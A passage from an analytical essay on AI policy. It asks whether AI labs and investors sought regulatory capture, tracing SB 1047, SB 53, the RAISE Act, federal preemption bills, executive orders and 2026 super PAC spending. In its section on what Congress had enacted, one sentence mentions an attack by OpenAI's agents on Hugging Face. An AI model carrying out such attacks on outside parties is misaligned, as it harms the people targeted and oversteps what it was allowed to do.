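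Amodei wrote to Newsom on behalf of Anthropic (2024) on 21 August, the same day as Kwon's letter. He judged the amended bill to be about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. He believed its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said Anthropic was not certain, and he did not ask Newsom to sign it. He thought companies like his could manage the burden and noted that the bill largely exempted smaller ones. He added that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had safety plans like those the bill required, while some other companies had none.

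Musk supported the bill more directly, writing on X on 26 August that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass it. His support is hard to interpret because he had warned about the dangers of AI for years and was suing OpenAI at the time.

### Andreessen Horowitz against the bill

Andreessen's firm was one of the bill's fiercest opponents. On 2 August, before the amendments, its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, told Wiener that the bill would increase concentration in the AI market (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). He wrote that large companies had "armies of lawyers" to deal with the paperwork, while start-ups would have to pay for outside counsel. Andreessen had made the same argument in 2023, before the bill was introduced.

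Ramaswamy gave two reasons why the exemption would not protect start-ups, and neither is convincing. He wrote that many had already raised well over $100 million to train their models, but the bill counted the cost of computing for one model, not the money a company had raised. He also wrote that at least three existing models exceeded a threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. That threshold applied to computing used to adapt a model the bill already covered, and the threshold for training a new model was more than three times as high.

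His argument about growth was stronger. He wrote that the computing used to train AI models was rising by a factor of 4.1 each year, so a fixed threshold would soon cover many more companies. The bill's cost test would have limited this effect, because a run of 10^26 FLOP would no longer be covered once falling prices took its cost below $100 million. Start-ups would have faced the bill's duties only if they also began to spend as much as the leading labs.

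Ramaswamy wrote that the bill had drawn objections from "nearly every major developer and investor in the AI ecosystem". In 2023 Andreessen had said that big companies wanted compliance costs that would protect them from start-ups. A year later, most of those companies opposed a bill that his firm said would protect them in this way.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, such as whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

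Newsom did not accept OpenAI's main argument, writing that a law for California alone "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. His stated reason for rejecting SB 1047 was that it covered only the largest, most expensive models, which also made it a poor tool for shutting out small rivals. That objection pointed towards a law that covered small developers too, which start-ups would have liked much less.

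It is unclear from his message how much the industry influenced him. Several of the largest AI companies opposed the bill, and eight of California's members of the House of Representatives asked him to veto it. In May, months before the bill reached him, he had warned at an AI event that over-regulation could put California in a "perilous position". He may have listened to the companies, but he already shared their concern for the state's AI industry.

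### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom then asked a group of academics and industry experts to recommend an approach. They proposed "trust but verify", and Wiener built SB 53 on that principle. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it, because it required disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. SB 53 also granted a smaller request that Dempsey had made for Anthropic in 2024, giving developers 15 days instead of 72 hours to report most safety incidents.

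OpenAI still wanted the federal government to take the lead. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have reduced OpenAI's own paperwork. It would hardly have hurt small competitors, because SB 53 already exempted them from its main duties. Meta was milder than in 2024 and called SB 53 a step in the right direction that still needed improvement.

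The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047. It had the same ban on unreasonably risky releases, and its maximum penalties matched SB 1047's for the cheapest model that bill covered. Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, attacked the RAISE Act as another foolish state law that would hurt the United States while its adversaries raced ahead. Anthropic took no official position, but its co-founder Jack Clark thought the bill was too broad and worried that its fines could endanger smaller companies. Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the bill's sponsors, replied that he had designed it not to apply to small companies.

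After Governor Hochul's December amendments brought the act close to SB 53, OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for it while continuing to call for a federal law.

Illinois has since enacted a frontier safety law as well. In September 2026, legislators from the three states urged the leading companies to agree on a pace for developing stronger models, with independent verification, according to *Bores, Didech and Wiener propose independently verified agreement* from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

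### OpenAI's earlier lobbying in Europe

OpenAI lobbied for lighter rules before it asked for licences. In 2022 it sent European officials a paper on the draft AI Act, arguing that general-purpose models such as GPT-3 were not high-risk in themselves. Time magazine reported this in June 2023, using documents it had obtained from the European Commission through freedom-of-information requests. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep detailed records, provide for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment before sale. This assessment is one of the closest things in the Act to a permit, though providers usually carry it out themselves.

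The draft that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 gave general-purpose models separate, lighter duties instead of treating them all as high-risk. Time found that the text included several of OpenAI's suggestions. A month earlier, Altman had said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he quickly withdrew the remark.

OpenAI resisted stricter treatment of the models it was already selling, and soon afterwards asked American senators to license more powerful ones that did not yet exist. Someone could sincerely hold both positions, because GPT-3 was far less capable than the systems Altman feared. But a company that wanted credit for supporting regulation without the burden of complying with it would have behaved in the same way. SB 1047 helps to tell these explanations apart, because OpenAI also opposed that bill, which covered only very large models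 of the kind Altman had said should need a licence.

### Does this opposition refute the prediction?

If the largest companies were seeking capture through over-regulation, we would expect them to support costly rules, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Their opposition is strong evidence that the labs did not want just any regulation that fear of catastrophe could produce. It is weaker evidence that they would have opposed a rule that shut out rivals. Like the hypothetical audit rule that exempts small firms, SB 1047 would not have removed any small competitors, so a company that hoped for a cartel had little reason to support it.

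The bill could have given the leading companies some advantages. If compliance cost every covered developer $5 million per model, it would add 5 percent to the cost of a $100 million training run but only 0.5 percent to a $1 billion run, so it would weigh most heavily on the companies just behind the leaders. The bill would also have made publishing a model's parameters riskier than keeping them private. If OpenAI and Google had mainly wanted to hold back Meta and the next group of challengers, they would have had a reason to support the bill. They opposed it, which counts against Gurley's and Ng's claim that fear of open source was driving the big companies' lobbying, at least by 2024.

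The capture theory fits Anthropic better. Anthropic already had a safety plan, and SB 1047 would have imposed similar costs on competitors without one, much as the scrubber rule helped producers of high-sulphur coal. But most of those competitors were large companies. Dempsey also asked that officials be able to raise the computing threshold so that the bill would cover fewer models over time, whereas a company trying to shut out competitors would have wanted it to cover more.

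### Did the labs prefer licences to liability?

Someone who still believes the prediction of 2023 could reply that the labs want licensing but not liability. A licence keeps out companies that cannot get one, and its holder can tell a court that the government approved the product. Liability grows with the damage, and a company with billions of dollars has more to lose than a start-up that would go bankrupt. SB 1047 imposed liability and did not require a licence, so the labs could have opposed it and still wanted a licensing regime.

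Some evidence supports this reply. CCIA's complaint was about liability, and Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, told The Markup that liability was "alien to tech" and was what worried the companies. SB 53 then met a warmer reception. *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* suggests this was because SB 53 was less severe and no longer made companies liable for harm. But SB 53 also left out the annual audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on unreasonably risky releases, so its reception cannot show which provision the companies had minded most.

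Anthropic's requests contradict the reply. Dempsey wanted to remove the new regulator, the part of the bill most like a licensing authority, and keep liability after a catastrophe. OpenAI's conduct does not fit the reply well either. Kwon did not list liability among his objections to SB 1047. In 2025, when SB 53 no longer contained that liability, OpenAI still sought a way around the state's requirements. In Europe, it had argued against putting its models in the category that required an assessment before sale.

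OpenAI also passed up a chance to renew its request for licences. When Kwon listed the bills in Congress that the company supported, he left out the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, which would have created the kind of licensing body that Altman had requested. The framework also made companies legally accountable for harm, so OpenAI may have left it out because it disliked liability. But Kwon could have proposed a federal licence without liability, and he didn't.

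The reply works best for Microsoft, which asked for licences in 2023 and stayed neutral on SB 1047. OpenAI seems to have wanted light federal rules, and by 2024 it had stopped asking for a licence in its letters to legislators. A direct test would require a bill with a licensing regime and no new liability. Neither California nor New York considered one in these debates, so the labs never had to take a position on one.

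## Did the labs get state AI laws overridden?

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law overriding the states' AI rules, although OpenAI, Google, several wealthy investors and the Trump administration had pressed for one. The administration turned instead to lawsuits and threats to withhold money, and Colorado rewrote its AI law while the Justice Department was challenging it in court. Anthropic opposed the broadest proposal and said it would accept preemption only by a strict federal law.

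### The requests of March 2025

After Trump returned to office, the White House invited comments on a national AI plan. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that companies work voluntarily with the federal government and that federal law exempt them from state AI rules in return. It argued that many state laws would burden American developers while their Chinese competitors ignored the rules. Google asked for federal law to preempt state laws on frontier models. Anthropic did not ask for preemption, and its comments were mainly about testing models for national-security risks and controlling chip exports.

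In 2023 Altman wanted a federal agency that could refuse a licence. Under the 2025 proposal, taking part in the federal system would be voluntary, so a company that opted out might face no AI-specific rules. OpenAI also had a more ordinary reason to want preemption, since complying with fifty slightly different definitions of a frontier model would cost a company money without making anyone safer. But a single strict federal rule would solve that problem as well as a lax one.

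### The ten-year moratorium

In 2025 House Republicans made the first attempt in Congress to override state AI laws, putting a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation into Trump's budget bill. The proposal left out even the voluntary half of OpenAI's bargain. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort in the Senate and argued that state rules would hold back the market. State attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators protested (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a LawAI researcher who supports federal safety rules for frontier models, writes that the ban would have spared laws that apply to everyone, such as fraud law, but replaced laws written specifically for AI with "essentially nothing".

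On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, but opposition to preemption was weaker than that margin suggests. Cruz had just negotiated a five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to protect her state's laws on children and musicians. When she withdrew, he no longer had the votes, and he too voted to remove the ban. Many Republicans who voted with him still wanted a federal law overriding state rules.

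Amodei had attacked the ban in The New York Times in June. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* quotes him calling it "far too blunt an instrument", because AI was changing too fast to lock in policy for ten years. He wrote that a ban without a federal plan would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. He proposed a national transparency standard requiring developers to publish how they test their models and reduce the risks.

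Amodei did not reject preemption in principle. He suggested that states could pass narrow transparency laws, which a national standard could later supersede. Anthropic already voluntarily published the kind of information these laws would require, so complying would have added little burden.

### An executive order instead of a law

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, when Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, sought to add a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the annual defence bill, which often carries unrelated measures. Trump supported him on Truth Social, calling for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, called the idea a poison pill.

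Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology told Quinlan that the new attempt reflected the technology industry's priorities and its growing spending on lobbying. Walter opposed preemption, and heavy spending on lobbying does not prove that the lobbying changed Scalise's mind. Trump already agreed with the labs when they lobbied him, and he gave his own reasons, including competition with China and his complaint that some states wanted to put "Woke AI" into people's hands.

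The final defence bill left out the ban. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to create a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some funding from a federal broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

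An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Congress can override one, and a court can strike one down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, made this point soon after Trump signed the order. The order's power came from the threat of lawsuits and lost money, which might persuade a state to change its law before a judge ruled.

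An AI lab may have helped weaken a state law in Colorado. In 2024 the state passed an AI Act against algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

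Colorado's rewrite of its AI act is the closest thing to a success for a frontier lab, but it is hard to say how much the lawsuits mattered. Polis had signed the original act with reservations, the legislature had already postponed it, and local businesses had also wanted changes. The act was not about catastrophic risk, so the rewrite did not affect the frontier safety laws in California and New York.

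The administration also pursued preemption through Congress and the Federal Trade Commission. On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's was preempted to the extent it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law.

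### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, two members of the House, California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed the first detailed federal bargain, a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him. Trahan wrote that Anthropic's April announcement of its Mythos model, which had unprecedented cyberattack abilities, had persuaded her to support a federal bill.

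Fear of AI did help preemption, though not in the way the labs' accusers expected in 2023. Alarm about a model made a Democrat willing to give up state laws in exchange for federal safety rules.

For three years, the draft would have frozen state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though states could still have regulated how people use AI. As Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains, developers with revenue above $500 million would have had to publish safety plans, as they do under California's SB 53. Penalties would have been up to $1 million for each day of a violation, so a month-long violation could have led to about $30 million in penalties, thirty times SB 53's maximum.

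The draft also provided for independent audits. A federal agency would have licensed the auditors and set rules on their conflicts of interest. Bullock considered this a real improvement on the state laws. Under the frontier safety law that Illinois passed in 2026, developers will choose and pay their auditors. He expects those auditors to compete for customers by causing them the least trouble, and he doubts that any state government has the expertise to prevent this. He also argued that SB 53 lets a company comply with a vague plan, and cited xAI's as an example.

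Bullock nevertheless concluded that the draft would do more harm than good as written, because its preemption clause was too broad. Trahan's office had listed the state laws it expected the draft to override, including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and a California law on disclosing training data. Bullock thought courts would find more laws preempted, because they often consider what a state law does in practice, to stop legislators from getting around preemption with careful wording.

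In the case he cited, federal law prevented states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, so California banned the sale of meat from inhumanely treated pigs. The Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the ban because it in effect regulated the slaughterhouses. Similarly, a state might require companies that run chatbots to protect children. If they could comply only by retraining the model, a court might decide that the law regulated development. Bullock thought Texas's ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material would almost certainly be preempted.

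He worried even more about the draft's effect on future laws. As AI becomes more dangerous, states may want stricter rules than they would have considered in 2026, and the draft would have stopped them from passing those rules until 2029. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, said the draft would turn a floor for state legislation into "a federal ceiling".

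The best argument for the draft was that having no legislation might be worse. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw a model, and Bullock warned that without a law, officials would continue to act case by case, with little legal process. He wanted the sponsors to narrow the clause so that federal audits and reporting rules replaced only state laws on the same subjects.

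Anthropic set a similar condition in June 2026, saying it would accept preemption only by a federal law at least as strict as the one it was proposing. This was consistent with Amodei's view a year earlier that a national standard could replace state laws. OpenAI, by contrast, had been willing in March 2025 to see state laws preempted in exchange for voluntary cooperation.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan then separated the safety rules from the rest of their draft and introduced them on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presents the bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, but its preemption clause is much narrower. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk,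 independent audits, and incident reports. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, names the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. The clause would not affect laws that protect minors, rules for companies that merely use AI, or general laws. This is close to the exchange Bullock had called reasonable.

The duties increase with a developer's size, measured over the previous 36 months and including its affiliates.

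| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Register, publish and follow a safety plan, and pass an annual compliance audit |
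| Very large | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Keep a licensed outside assessor who judges whether the safeguards are adequate |

A start-up with $10 million in sales and $1 billion from investors would stay in the lowest tier. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so they could not gradually extend the rules to smaller firms. These rules would be an odd choice for a company that hoped to use regulation against start-ups.

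The bill would license developers' assessors but would not require developers themselves to get a licence. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final one 90 days, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

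The leading labs would also gain from this section. Officials could not use any other federal power to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, so they would have to follow the bill's procedure to repeat the action against Anthropic for that reason. A lab that had watched the events of June might consider that protection worth an audit.

Some critics of the June draft came to favor a later version. Nat Purser, who had been concerned about the earlier one, praised the narrower preemption and the strong audits in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces. Trahan went further in a revised summary published on 19 November, calling for "floor preemption", meaning that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive.

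A federal floor would remove most of what companies hope to get from preemption. California could still add requirements, and developers would have to follow both sets of rules. Lawyers would also have to settle which law protects people better. For example, a state might require incident reports within a day but cover only half as many companies as the federal law. Either law could be called more protective, and whether the state law survived would depend on which one was judged to be.

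In September, senators were working on a separate draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which cites Reuters. This combination is closer to the licensing that critics feared in 2023 than anything in the House bills. But the government would still have to act first to block an unsafe model, and Congress had not adopted the plan.

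### Money for the 2026 elections

The campaign for preemption also reached the elections, mostly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest super PAC network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and receives significant support from Anthropic. Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

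Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, according to filings cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. The campaign's aim of removing rules is consistent with what Andreessen wanted in 2023, but his funding the same campaign as the president of a leading lab doesn't fit well with his view then that big labs and start-up investors were on opposite sides.

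Totals for Leading the Future vary because some include pledges and affiliated groups. The network announced in April 2026 that it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In June, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026) reported that it had raised more than $75 million and spent $23.5 million, citing OpenSecrets, which compiles federal filings, for the spending figure. The lower total is consistent with the $50 million that Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) reported in February plus the $25 million that the main committee raised in the first quarter.

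Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit linked to Public First. Anthropic said the group opposed federal efforts to freeze state progress "without adequate federal safeguards", which matches the company's own position on legislation. Public First Action does not disclose its donors, and this gift is public because Anthropic chose to disclose it. Carson told a reporter, in a story reposted by Rep. Lieu's office, that employees of OpenAI and Google had also donated. According to the same story, the two networks agree on some safeguards and are not completely opposed even on preemption.

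Meta's own committees had spent only $1.9 million by 22 June, according to an anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026). That probably understates the total, because the committees focus on state elections, where spending often does not appear in federal filings.

Both camps had spent millions of dollars by the summer, but trackers disagree about which had spent more. Fortune (2026) counted $22 million from groups that favour lighter rules and nearly $28 million from groups that favour stronger ones, while the anonymous tracker counted $26.3 million from Leading the Future and $18.9 million from Public First.

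### What the money bought

More than a quarter of the cycle's spending went into the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where one of the candidates was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher.

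Leading the Future could present this as a warning to other legislators who write safety laws. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat did not go to an opponent of regulation. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes an advocate who noticed that Leading the Future did not celebrate the result and guessed that the group knew it was not responsible. The outcome does show that $15 million was not enough to win the primary for the best-known author of a state AI law.

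The threat did not work against Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah. The White House had pressed him to drop his AI transparency bill. He attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate and won.

Many of the advertisements had little to do with AI policy. In Texas, Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a congressional candidate, that called him a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to beat China, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Gober won his primary. Advertisements like this one don't test whether voters want federal preemption. They are more likely to make a future member of Congress willing to listen to a donor, and nobody can yet measure the value of that.

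Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican in the South Carolina Senate race, than on any other candidate in the November general election. Two of its committees spent $4.8 million to help her, and she lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest contests also lost. Across the whole cycle, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to figures Stan takes from the tracker Tech Influence Watch.

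Democrats won the House, so the losses may have more to do with a bad year for Republicans than with AI money. Leading the Future also put most of its general-election money into safe seats, where a high success rate would not show that its spending worked. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Even if he was right about the elections, Leading the Future's donors can still lobby the winners.

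### What Congress had enacted by December 2026

None of the attempts at preemption had become law. On 16 September ten members of the House from both parties, led by Lori Trahan and Don Beyer, urged House leaders to take up the AI bills that committees had approved over the summer, none of which had reached the floor. *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from Trahan's office, links the appeal to the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act had not cleared committee. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where it had been since the day it was introduced.

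In early December, Congress was still negotiating the annual defence bill and could in principle add an agreement on AI to it, as Scalise had hoped a year earlier. The full House had passed one version by mid-October, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

Bills that do not pass by early January 2027 expire with the current Congress and must be reintroduced. Broadband Breakfast expects the argument to move to the new Democratic House, where Trahan's floor would have a better chance than the White House's "minimally burdensome" standard. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois still stand.

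## Was AI policy captured by weakening the rules instead?

Several AI rules became weaker after companies or investors pressed for changes, so there is more evidence for capture through under-regulation than for the cartel of licensed companies that Andreessen described. The evidence is incomplete because researchers have documented how companies try to influence AI policy but haven't measured how often the companies succeed, and many officials wanted light rules for their own reasons.

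### What experts feared in early 2024

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, around the time Wiener introduced SB 1047. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States, Britain and the European Union. They did not approach anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models.

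Most interviewees worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three raised the possibility that companies would use AI policy against competitors. One of them, a think-tank executive, thought AI companies were not yet seeking regulatory moats because they had not succeeded commercially. Another, an economist, said that talk of barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" when a training run costs a billion dollars. That is a good argument about start-ups that hope to compete at the frontier, but it has little bearing on open-weight developers or the companies just behind the leaders.

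A former congressional staffer made an argument closer to the accusation of 2023. The staffer thought a large company may want the law to require what it already does, because compliance then costs it little and its competitors have to catch up. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, fits this description.

Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was already captured, although many disliked how much influence the industry had. Agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, came up most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews. Companies told officials, for example, that regulation would make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China, and they published voluntary safety policies that could become the model for legislation. Lobbying and other direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, and donations and gifts in only four. Donations might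 have come up more often if the interviews had taken place after the super PACs of 2025 and 2026.

The majority's fear has been a more accurate forecast of what the labs would ask for than Andreessen's. OpenAI later opposed SB 1047 and asked for preemption. But the researchers interviewed only 17 people, chosen for their expertise and availability, which is not enough to show how common a view is. The interviewees were also judging a period before the United States had any frontier safety law to capture.

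The interviewees also disagreed about what AI regulation is for, which makes capture harder to identify. They named 14 goals, and only preventing harm came up in more than seven interviews.

### A count of 249 instances

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of capture in news coverage. They listed 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, the "revolving door" through which people move between government and the companies it oversees, exaggerated claims about technology, and disregard for existing law. They marked 249 instances in 100 articles.

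Seventy-five of the articles were Reuters reports from the months around the Bletchley Park summit, the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, and the later AI summits in Seoul and Paris. The other 25 came from a collection that the researchers had shared among themselves because the articles dealt with regulation and capture. All 25 contained at least one mechanism, while 11 of the Reuters articles contained none. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the shared articles and 3 percent of the Reuters articles. The totals therefore depend heavily on who chose the articles and on what Reuters considered news.

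Forty-nine articles also reported an argument that, in the researchers' view, served to justify capture. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15. Appeals to the national interest, usually warnings about falling behind other countries, were the next most common, followed by competitiveness in 12 articles.

Catastrophe is not among the 11 recurring arguments. This is evidence against the 2023 account, because the Reuters sample begins in October 2023, when LeCun and Ng were accusing companies of using fear of extinction to win protection. If that fear had been a common excuse in the coverage, it would probably have appeared in these months.

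The method could have missed some talk of catastrophe, though. Birhane and colleagues treated companies posing as guardians of safety as a separate mechanism, "ethics washing", so some of that talk may be counted there rather than among the arguments. They also kept only headlines containing words from a list that included company names, "summit" and "policy" but not "safety", "risk" or "extinction".

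The coding required a lot of judgment. Two people read each of the 100 articles separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had no mechanism in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion, but another team might have reached a different total.

Some of the 249 instances also fall outside Wei and colleagues' definition of capture. Disregard for existing laws was one of the mechanisms that Birhane and colleagues found most often. A company that ignores copyright law may harm the public, but it has not influenced a policymaker by doing so.

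They say they did not try to measure how much capture occurred or what caused it, but they conclude that policymakers should treat the industry's influence as an emergency. A count of reported behaviour cannot establish that there is an emergency. Their results are better evidence about how companies argue. In this sample, companies and sympathetic officials argued against regulation by talking about innovation and bureaucracy.

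### Safety research as a reason not to legislate

Fear of catastrophe could also have helped companies obtain weak rules. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies use their work on AI safety to steer governments away from binding law. They build on the work of the legal scholar Tim Wu, who showed in 2003 how the programmers of file-sharing networks designed their software to get around copyright law. Yew and Judge think technology can also influence future laws.

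They call this "regulatory backburning", after the firefighters' practice of burning vegetation in a wildfire's path to deprive the fire of fuel. A lab promises to add certain protections if tests show its model has a dangerous ability, and presents the tests as rigorous enough to make this promise meaningful. But when legislators propose a law, the lab says the science of testing is too young. In his letter on SB 1047, Amodei called this immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI also told American officials that methods for evaluating risk were "nascent" and that the government should help develop them.

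Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI help pay for some of the outside research that gives the tests their authority, through a fund for independent work on AI safety. The British government's testing institute often does not publish its findings about their models, so the public has to trust the testing without being able to check it.

The labs' two positions are compatible, however, because a test can be good enough to guide a company that can revise it next month and still be too unreliable to put in a statute. Anthropic's trouble applying its policy is a good reason to be cautious about copying such policies into law. The labs' argument can be correct even if it serves their interests, and Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety techniques don't work.

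Later events support their account only in part. Anthropic welcomed SB 53, which makes companies' safety plans enforceable, and it would have had little reason to do so if it had published its own plan just to keep legislators away. But each company still writes its own plan, so the industry kept much of its control over the standards.

The White House Accord of September 2026 looks more like backburning because it is voluntary. But its reported author was Zuckerberg, whose chief AI scientist had dismissed the fear of extinction in 2023. A company can prefer voluntary rules without ever having warned of catastrophe.

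Deepak P (2024), in *AI Safety*, worries that the "AI safety" label could make exploitative systems look acceptable. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues in *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* that the companies welcomed oversight only while they could lead it. As evidence, it contrasts the government's willingness to rely on the industry's expertise in 2024 with the industry's campaign against SB 1047.

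### The accusation as a lobbying tool

In reverse regulatory capture, an industry complains of regulatory capture to defeat a rule it dislikes. The complaint appeals to people who distrust big companies and might otherwise support regulation. It also lets the industry avoid arguing that its product is safe.

Political scientists and sociologists had studied accusations of regulatory capture before they were made about AI policy. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, examined 41 regulations and guidance documents from the Food and Drug Administration and argued that groups that fail to get what they want are more likely to call the process captured. Adler (2021), in *Framing disruption*, studied how officials in Boston came to support deregulating taxis and other rides for hire. She found that the idea of capture made deregulation look legitimate, even though the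 officials' job was to regulate.

Opponents of AI rules still use the capture argument. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that legislators who hurry to protect the public may expose the public to capture, because they depend on dominant technology companies for expertise. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists capture among its objections to a central AI regulator, but concedes that the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. This concession is more credible because it weakens the paper's case.

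One test of whether an accusation of regulatory capture is sincere is how the accuser responds to a rule that makes capture harder. Andreessen Horowitz fought SB 1047 even though the bill did not require developers to get permission and spared small ones. Someone who mainly feared a cartel should have found it less objectionable than a licensing law.

This suggests that the firm objected to AI regulation in general and that capture was the most persuasive of its reasons. But the firm may have sincerely worried that the thresholds would eventually cover start-ups.

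### Did the warnings prevent the licences?

Some evidence suggests that the warnings of 2023 persuaded legislators not to require licences. When Wiener told the AI community in 2024 that he had rejected licences, he evidently knew that many of its members feared them. Opponents of AI rules also seem to have led Trump to cut back his executive order in 2026. But the stronger version of the order may not have contained a licence, and Trump dropped it three years after Andreessen's essay.

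Hawley's conduct suggests the opposite. He warned of captured agencies before any of the four accusers spoke, but later proposed a licensing body anyway.

Congress also fails to pass most AI legislation, whoever supports it. Preemption failed even though the president backed it, so a licensing bill with fewer powerful backers would probably have failed even if Andreessen hadn't opposed it. Licensing also had critics outside the industry, such as Kapoor and Narayanan, and OpenAI had apparently stopped asking for it by 2024.

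How much credit the warnings deserve depends on how likely a licensing law was without them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the warnings reduced the chance from 10 percent to 5 percent and never made a law more likely. Then 95 of every 100 cases would end without a law, but 90 of those would have done so anyway, so the warnings would have made the difference in 5 of the 95, or one in 19. If they had instead reduced the chance from 60 percent to 30 percent, they would have made the difference in 30 of 70, or about 43 percent. Given Congress's record on AI, the first set of numbers is closer to the truth.

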